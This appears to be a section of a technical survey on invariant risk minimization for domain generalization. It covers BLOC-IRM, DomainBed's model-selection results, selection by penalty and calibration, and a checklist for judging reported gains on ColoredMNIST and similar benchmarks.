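DIVA's loss terms do not include IRMv1 or V-REx, and its rule for lowering the targets seems unsuitable for those penalties. On ColoredMNIST, a randomly initialized network has almost no penalty, so the first target would be near zero and the controller would counteract any learning. After ERM pretraining, the V-REx target would start near 0.0047. The controller would lower it further only if the training loss fell below the ERM solution's 0.354, but the invariant rule has a loss of 0.562. The targets would therefore stay close to the ERM solution's penalty.

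*DLC* (2026) replaces the controller's formula with a language model, LLaMA-3 8B, which receives recent performance measures and the current weights and outputs new weights. The method is for image restoration, where those measures reflect the actual goal. In domain generalization, accuracy in the training environments can improve because the network relies more on a spurious feature, so such feedback could push the weights in the wrong direction.

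### BLOC-IRM and the two-level problem

BLOC-IRM, by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, brings back an approximate form of the inner minimization that IRMv1 avoids. Each training step works as follows:

1. Start from the shared classifier $w$ and take one gradient step on each environment's loss, which gives a classifier $w^{(e)}$ for each environment.
2. Average these classifiers to get $w^*$, which makes the predictions and is the starting point for the next step.
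3. Update the featurizer to lower

$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(w^*\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w^*\circ\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The average $w^*$ depends on the featurizer because the gradients in step 1 depend on it. The update in step 3 therefore passes gradients back through step 1, so it accounts for how the classifiers would change if the representation changed. The second term is a stationarity penalty, which is zero when a small change to $w^*$ would not reduce the risk in any environment. Without it, the average classifier was far from optimal in the individual environments.

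With a single inner step of plain gradient descent, the separate classifiers make no difference, because averaging the results of one step on each environment's loss gives the same classifier as one step on the average loss. They can make a difference with more inner steps or with Adam, which rescales each classifier's step separately. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues used Adam on ColoredMNIST.

IRMv0 is the natural comparison, since it has the same penalty but trains the classifier and featurizer together. The table gives accuracy with small batches, averaged over several test environments and ten runs.

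| Average accuracy (%) | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv0 | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 49.19 | 68.33 | 68.37 | 68.71 | 69.47 |
| ColoredObject | 41.11 | 64.42 | 62.39 | 65.11 | 65.97 |
| CifarMnist | 40.39 | 61.49 | 60.14 | 62.99 | 63.69 |
| CelebA | 72.38 | 72.49 | 72.42 | 72.93 | 73.35 |
| VLCS | 63.23 | 62.72 | 62.59 | 63.33 | 63.62 |
| PACS | 69.95 | 68.93 | 68.72 | 69.34 | 70.31 |

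BLOC-IRM had the highest average on all six datasets. It beat IRMv0 by about 3.6 points on ColoredObject and CifarMnist, which suggests that the two-level training helps. It beat IRMv1 by only 1.6 points on ColoredObject, and the gap between the best and worst environments hardly changed (4.10 points compared with 4.18).

On PACS, BLOC-IRM's average score was only 0.36 points higher than ERM's and 0.10 higher than Fishr's. The average covers all four visual styles, three of which were in the training data, so it is a weak test of performance in a new environment. The gap between the best and worst styles was slightly larger for BLOC-IRM than for ERM.

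The choice of penalty also affects accuracy. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues replaced the stationarity penalty, accuracy on ColoredMNIST fell from 69.5% to 67.1% with IRMv1 and to 62.7% with V-REx.

BLOC-IRM removes the fixed dummy classifier but adds two hyperparameters, the number and size of the inner steps. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues still set the penalty's weight and starting time by hand.

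## Choosing among finished runs and judging a reported result

Every method described so far has settings to tune, so practitioners end up with many finished networks and have to pick one. They usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, but when a spurious feature is strong, this rule leads them to the wrong network.

### Why validation accuracy favours the spurious feature

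On the original ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label correctly on 85% of the training images and shape on 75%. Held-out images from the same environments have the same link between colour and label, so a network that uses colour also beats an invariant one by about 10 points in validation. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of this gap but does not remove it.

A search over the penalty weight λ adds to the problem because it usually includes weights too small to have any effect, and the runs with those weights tend to have the highest validation accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most methods in DomainBed can match ERM because some settings make them behave like ERM.

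The rule works when the spurious feature does not help across the training environments combined. DomainBed's version of ColoredMNIST has three environments, in which colour agrees with the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, and each serves as the test environment in turn. With the 90% environment held out, colour agrees with the label on 45% of the training images. Shape is the better predictor, so models that rely on it have higher validation accuracy. This is why both ERM and IRMv1 score above 70% in two of the three test environments and about 10% in the third.

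*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no selection rule that uses only the training environments can always be right. If two saved networks disagree on some input, a test environment could consist of that input alone, and its label could make either network the better choice. Every selection rule therefore relies on an assumption about how the test environment differs from the training ones.

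### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- Training-environment validation chooses the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation trains with one training environment missing, tests on that environment, and repeats this for each of them. It then retrains on all the environments with the settings that had the best average.
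- Test-environment validation chooses by accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, and they limited it to one look at each network at the end of training.

The study tried 20 random settings for each method in each test environment and repeated the whole search three times. The version published in 2021 covers 14 methods and 58,000 trained networks. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules, and no improvement was statistically significant.

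The next table uses results from the first version, which had nine methods. The last two columns average the six datasets other than ColoredMNIST.

| Selection rule | ERM, ColoredMNIST (%) | IRM, ColoredMNIST (%) | ERM, other datasets (%) | IRM, other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
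| Test-environment validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

IRM has a clear advantage only on ColoredMNIST, and only when the selection uses test data. Across the other datasets, it trails ERM under every selection rule, mostly because of low scores on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and other images.

Choosing settings by leaving one environment out gave the worst results on ColoredMNIST, even though it seems like the right test of invariance. With two training environments, each network trains on only one, so an invariance penalty has no second environment to compare it with. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, a network trained on either one does very badly on the other. A constant output scores 50%, so this method can favour settings that learn almost nothing. It needs at least three training environments for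 an invariance penalty to have any effect during validation.

DomainBed is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than about other kinds of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except ColoredMNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. They recommend using ERM or CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments.

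Two studies from 2026 report similar results for other methods and data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* compared training objectives for recognizing activities from phone sensors, choosing runs by validation in the training environments. In one of its two test settings, no alternative significantly beat ERM and several did significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from ERM. The strongest alternative, a refined form of ERM called ERM++, beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* tested a method that rescales features. Over 384 runs, its average was below ERM's on all four datasets. This method is not an invariance penalty, but the result shows that ERM remains hard to beat under equal tuning.

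### Selecting by loss and penalty together

If validation accuracy favours colour, the penalty itself could help to identify the better run. Chen and colleagues proposed such a rule along with the PAIR optimizer. It works in four steps:

1. In each run, discard the early part of training, before the network has converged.
2. Give every remaining saved step a score, which is a weighted sum of the training loss and the penalties. Keep the step with the best score.
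3. Discard runs with low validation accuracy. The cutoff lies a chosen fraction of the way from the lowest accuracy among the runs to the highest.
4. Choose the run with the best score among those left.

The weights come from earlier runs. Chen and colleagues took the ratio of the loss to each penalty and multiplied it by 100, so the penalties dominate the score. (The paper's algorithm selects the highest score, but a high weighted sum means a high loss and penalty, so the lowest sum must be what they intended.)

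For example, among the idealized ColoredMNIST rules, with a weight of 10,000 on the IRMv1 penalty, the ERM solution scores about 33, the constant output 0.693 and the invariant rule 0.562. The invariant rule has the lowest score, but the constant output is close, which is why step 3 matters. If validation accuracy ranges from 50% to 85%, a cutoff halfway between them removes collapsed runs and keeps the invariant rule at 75%. A cutoff more than 71% of the way up removes the invariant rule too.

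The score also has to be computed on held-out data. A network that has memorized its training images with a margin of 10 would score about 0.002 on them and easily be chosen. Chen and colleagues computed the losses on training batches, so their rule could choose such a network.

The table gives their results for IRMv1. On PACS, unlike the other two datasets, both columns also used validation data from the test environment.

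| Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy alone | PAIR rule |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, colour agrees on 90% | 72.3 | 67.4 |
| ColoredMNIST, colour agrees on 80% | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| ColoredMNIST, colour agrees on 10% | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| ColoredMNIST, average | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| PACS, worst style | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| Camera-trap photographs, worst location | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Camera-trap photographs, average | 44.9 | 41.1 |

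Accuracy in the worst ColoredMNIST environment rose by 14.3 points to 24.2%, still far below the 50% of random guessing. The other two environments lost accuracy, so the average hardly moved. The worst PACS style gained only 0.8 points. On the camera-trap photographs, the worst location gained 1.4 points while the average fell by 3.8.

Chen and colleagues' search probably contained better runs than their rule selected. In the DomainBed results, IRM averaged 70.2% on ColoredMNIST with test-environment validation. Even if it reached the 75% ceiling in the two easier environments, it must have scored at least about 60% in the third. Although Chen and colleagues ran a separate search, the comparison suggests that their rule missed most of the available improvement. They describe the rule mainly as a way to demonstrate the selection problem.

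### How much test data contributes to published scores

Most of the high published ColoredMNIST scores depend on using test data to choose runs or settings. In the DomainBed runs of Khezeli and colleagues, IRMv1 scored 9.9% under reversed colours with ordinary validation and 63.3% when they chose runs using data from the test environment. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, Chen and colleagues, and Yoshida and Slavakis state that they used test data to choose settings.

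Such a score is still useful for showing whether a method can reach the invariant solution at all, but it does not predict what someone without test data would get. It is comparable only with baselines selected in the same way, because ERM's average rose from 52.0% to 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test environment to select runs.

Selecting runs by test accuracy also favors lucky runs. Suppose the settings make no difference and accuracy is normally distributed across runs. The best of 20 runs would then be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 about 1.2. On Camelyon17, where a standard deviation of 7 points is common, a method tried with 20 settings would appear about 5 points better than an equally good one tried with 5.

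### Testing at more than one colour rate

Most ColoredMNIST papers report accuracy in a single test environment, where colour disagrees with the label on 90% of images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that this can give a misleading ranking. In that environment, IRM-Game did best, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. In environments where colour disagrees with the label on fewer than 40% of images, the order was reversed.

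IRMv1 and Fishr both averaged 67.1% over all 19 test environments, and IRM-Game averaged 65.5%. The order of the first two is uncertain because other tables in the same paper list Fishr at 67.5% and 67.9% with the same batch size.

A short calculation explains the reversal. Let $A$ be a network's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $D$ its accuracy on images whose colour disagrees. At a disagreement rate β, the expected accuracy is

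$$(1-\beta)A+\beta D.$$

This is a straight line in β, so the 19 environments measure only two quantities, $A$ and $D$. For an invariant network, $A=D$ and the line is flat. IRM-Game had a lower average than IRMv1 but a higher score at 90%, and its accuracy differed by 8.75 points between its best and worst environments. These figures are consistent only if its accuracy rises with β. It had apparently overcorrected and learned to use colour in reverse, which raises accuracy in the standard test environment without making the network invariant.

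The same calculation gives a selection rule that needs no test environment if the spurious feature is known and labelled. The training environments contain images whose colour disagrees with the label, so one can measure $A$ and $D$ on held-out training data and choose the run with the highest $\min(A, D)$. This minimum is 75% for the invariant rule, about 50% for a constant output on balanced classes and 0% for a rule that uses only colour. However, people often use an invariance penalty because they don't know what the spurious feature is.

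### Calibration as a second check

When the spurious feature is unknown, a network's confidence can give some information. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|,$$

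where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall into group $m$. A network that relies on an unstable feature should be overconfident where the feature is less reliable, so its calibration should vary between environments.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compared six methods in this way. The table shows each method's results averaged over rotated digits, PACS and VLCS. IB-IRM is IRMv1 plus a penalty on feature variance, which limits how much information the representation carries.

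| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Variance of ECE across environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| IRM-Game | 76.7 | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 17.0 |

The accuracies are close partly because Yoshida and Naganuma used test accuracy to choose a stopping threshold that would make them similar. Calibration differs much more, and IRMv1 has the highest accuracy but the least consistent calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma name IB-IRM as the most consistent method, though IRM-Game is slightly ahead on this measure. The ranking also changes between datasets. PAIR was the most consistent on PACS and the least consistent on rotated digits. With three seeds per result, the comparison supports checking calibration but not a firm ranking of methods.

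A model can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) in every environment without being invariant, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. A ColoredMNIST network that uses only colour and always predicts with 85% confidence is 5 points underconfident in one training environment and 5 points overconfident in the other, so its ECE is 0.05 in both. Comparing the signed difference, confidence minus accuracy, shows that the two environments differ.

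Calibration also fails as the only criterion for choosing a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs of methods including ERM, IRM and V-REx. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes, the checkpoint with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was the untrained network in 94.4% of runs. An untrained network has low confidence in every prediction and is nearly always wrong, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

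Their own rule, which builds on a 2021 proposal by Wald and colleagues, first keeps the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy. It then chooses among them by calibration and by the probability they assign to the correct answers. Over 360 runs on two datasets, the rule made the predicted probabilities more reliable in the test environment. Accuracy changed by +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +0.5. The rule lowered test accuracy by at least one point in 14% of all 540 runs. It could not select the invariant solution on ColoredMNIST, because that solution is 10 points below the best validation accuracy and the first step would discard it.

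### Gains shrink as the data become more realistic

An early study of language models shows how far a result on artificial data can overstate the benefit of IRM. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They started with a toy problem of single letters, then added an artificial marker to real sentences, and finally used shortcuts that occur naturally in the data, such as negation words that signal a contradiction. The experiments on real sentences used BERT, a leading language model at the time. The table gives results on test examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

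| Setting | ERM | IRMv1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy letters, accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Real sentences, artificial marker, accuracy (%) | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Real sentences, wording of the second sentence, accuracy (%) | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Real sentences, word overlap, F1 score | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 | 1.5 |

IRMv1's gain over ERM shrank partly because the real sentences contained better evidence than the shortcut, so ERM no longer relied on the shortcut alone. In the second experiment, a model trained without the marker was right about 89% of the time, while the marker predicted the correct label on only 80% of the training examples. The gain also shrank because IRMv1 never fully discarded the shortcut. On two test sets built by other researchers, IRMv1 did no better than ERM.

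IRMv1 did best when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. With less data, some runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Dranker and colleagues note that these runs can be filtered out using only the training environments, but they kept them in their reported results. A paper should state whether its average includes collapsed runs, because including them reflects the method's reliability, while excluding them shows what a user who filters them out would get.

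### Diagnosing a run

The table below combines these checks with the signs of failure from earlier sections. "Held-out" means new examples from the training environments, with the outputs rescaled to remove overconfidence before computing the IRMv1 penalty.

| Training loss and accuracy | Training penalty | Held-out penalty | Spread over seeds | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
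| Loss of the best constant predictor, accuracy at chance or the majority share | Near zero | Near zero | Small, or two clusters if only some seeds fail | Collapse | Start the penalty later or lower λ |
| Loss near zero, accuracy far above held-out accuracy | Near zero | High | Varies | Penalty overfitting | Use a narrower network, more data or fewer passes |
| Both close to ERM's | Close to ERM's | Close to ERM's | Similar to ERM's | Penalty too weak or too late | Raise λ tenfold and check the starting step |
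| Both good at first, then loss falls towards ERM's | Low, then rising | Low, then rising | Depends on the stopping time | Drift back to the spurious feature | Lower the learning rate and keep earlier checkpoints |
| Good in some seeds, poor in others | Varies | Varies | Large | Result depends on the starting point | Train on a frozen, richer representation |
| Loss above ERM's, accuracy above chance but low | Low | Low | Small | Useful feature missing, or a correct invariant rule on noisy labels | Compare with ERM on richer features |

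The last row is ambiguous because a successful invariant network also has a higher loss than ERM. The known 75% accuracy ceiling resolves this ambiguity on ColoredMNIST, but such a ceiling is rarely known for natural data. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) also describes test-set inseparability, in which the learned features do not separate the classes in the new environment. Ruling this out requires labelled data from that environment, since training logs are not enough.

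### Reading a paper's results

A reader can check most reported gains with five questions:

1. How did the researchers choose the settings and the stopping time? If they used test data, the score is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Every method should have had the same number of trials, including ERM.
2. What did the network learn before the penalty started? The paper should give the length of ERM pretraining, the training loss at the switch and any pretrained model. A gain may come from a better start.
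3. How wide was the network, and how many examples did it train on? A penalty that works with 390 hidden units and 50,000 images can fail with a larger network or less data.
4. How many seeds does each average cover? Suppose runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the true difference between two methods is $d$ points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about $16(s/d)^2$ runs. That is 16 runs for a 2-point difference with a spread of 2 points, but about 87 for a 3-point difference on Camelyon17 with a spread of 7.
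5. Did ERM have the same start? The baseline should use the same representation, frozen or not, with the same optimizer, number of updates and weighting of environments.
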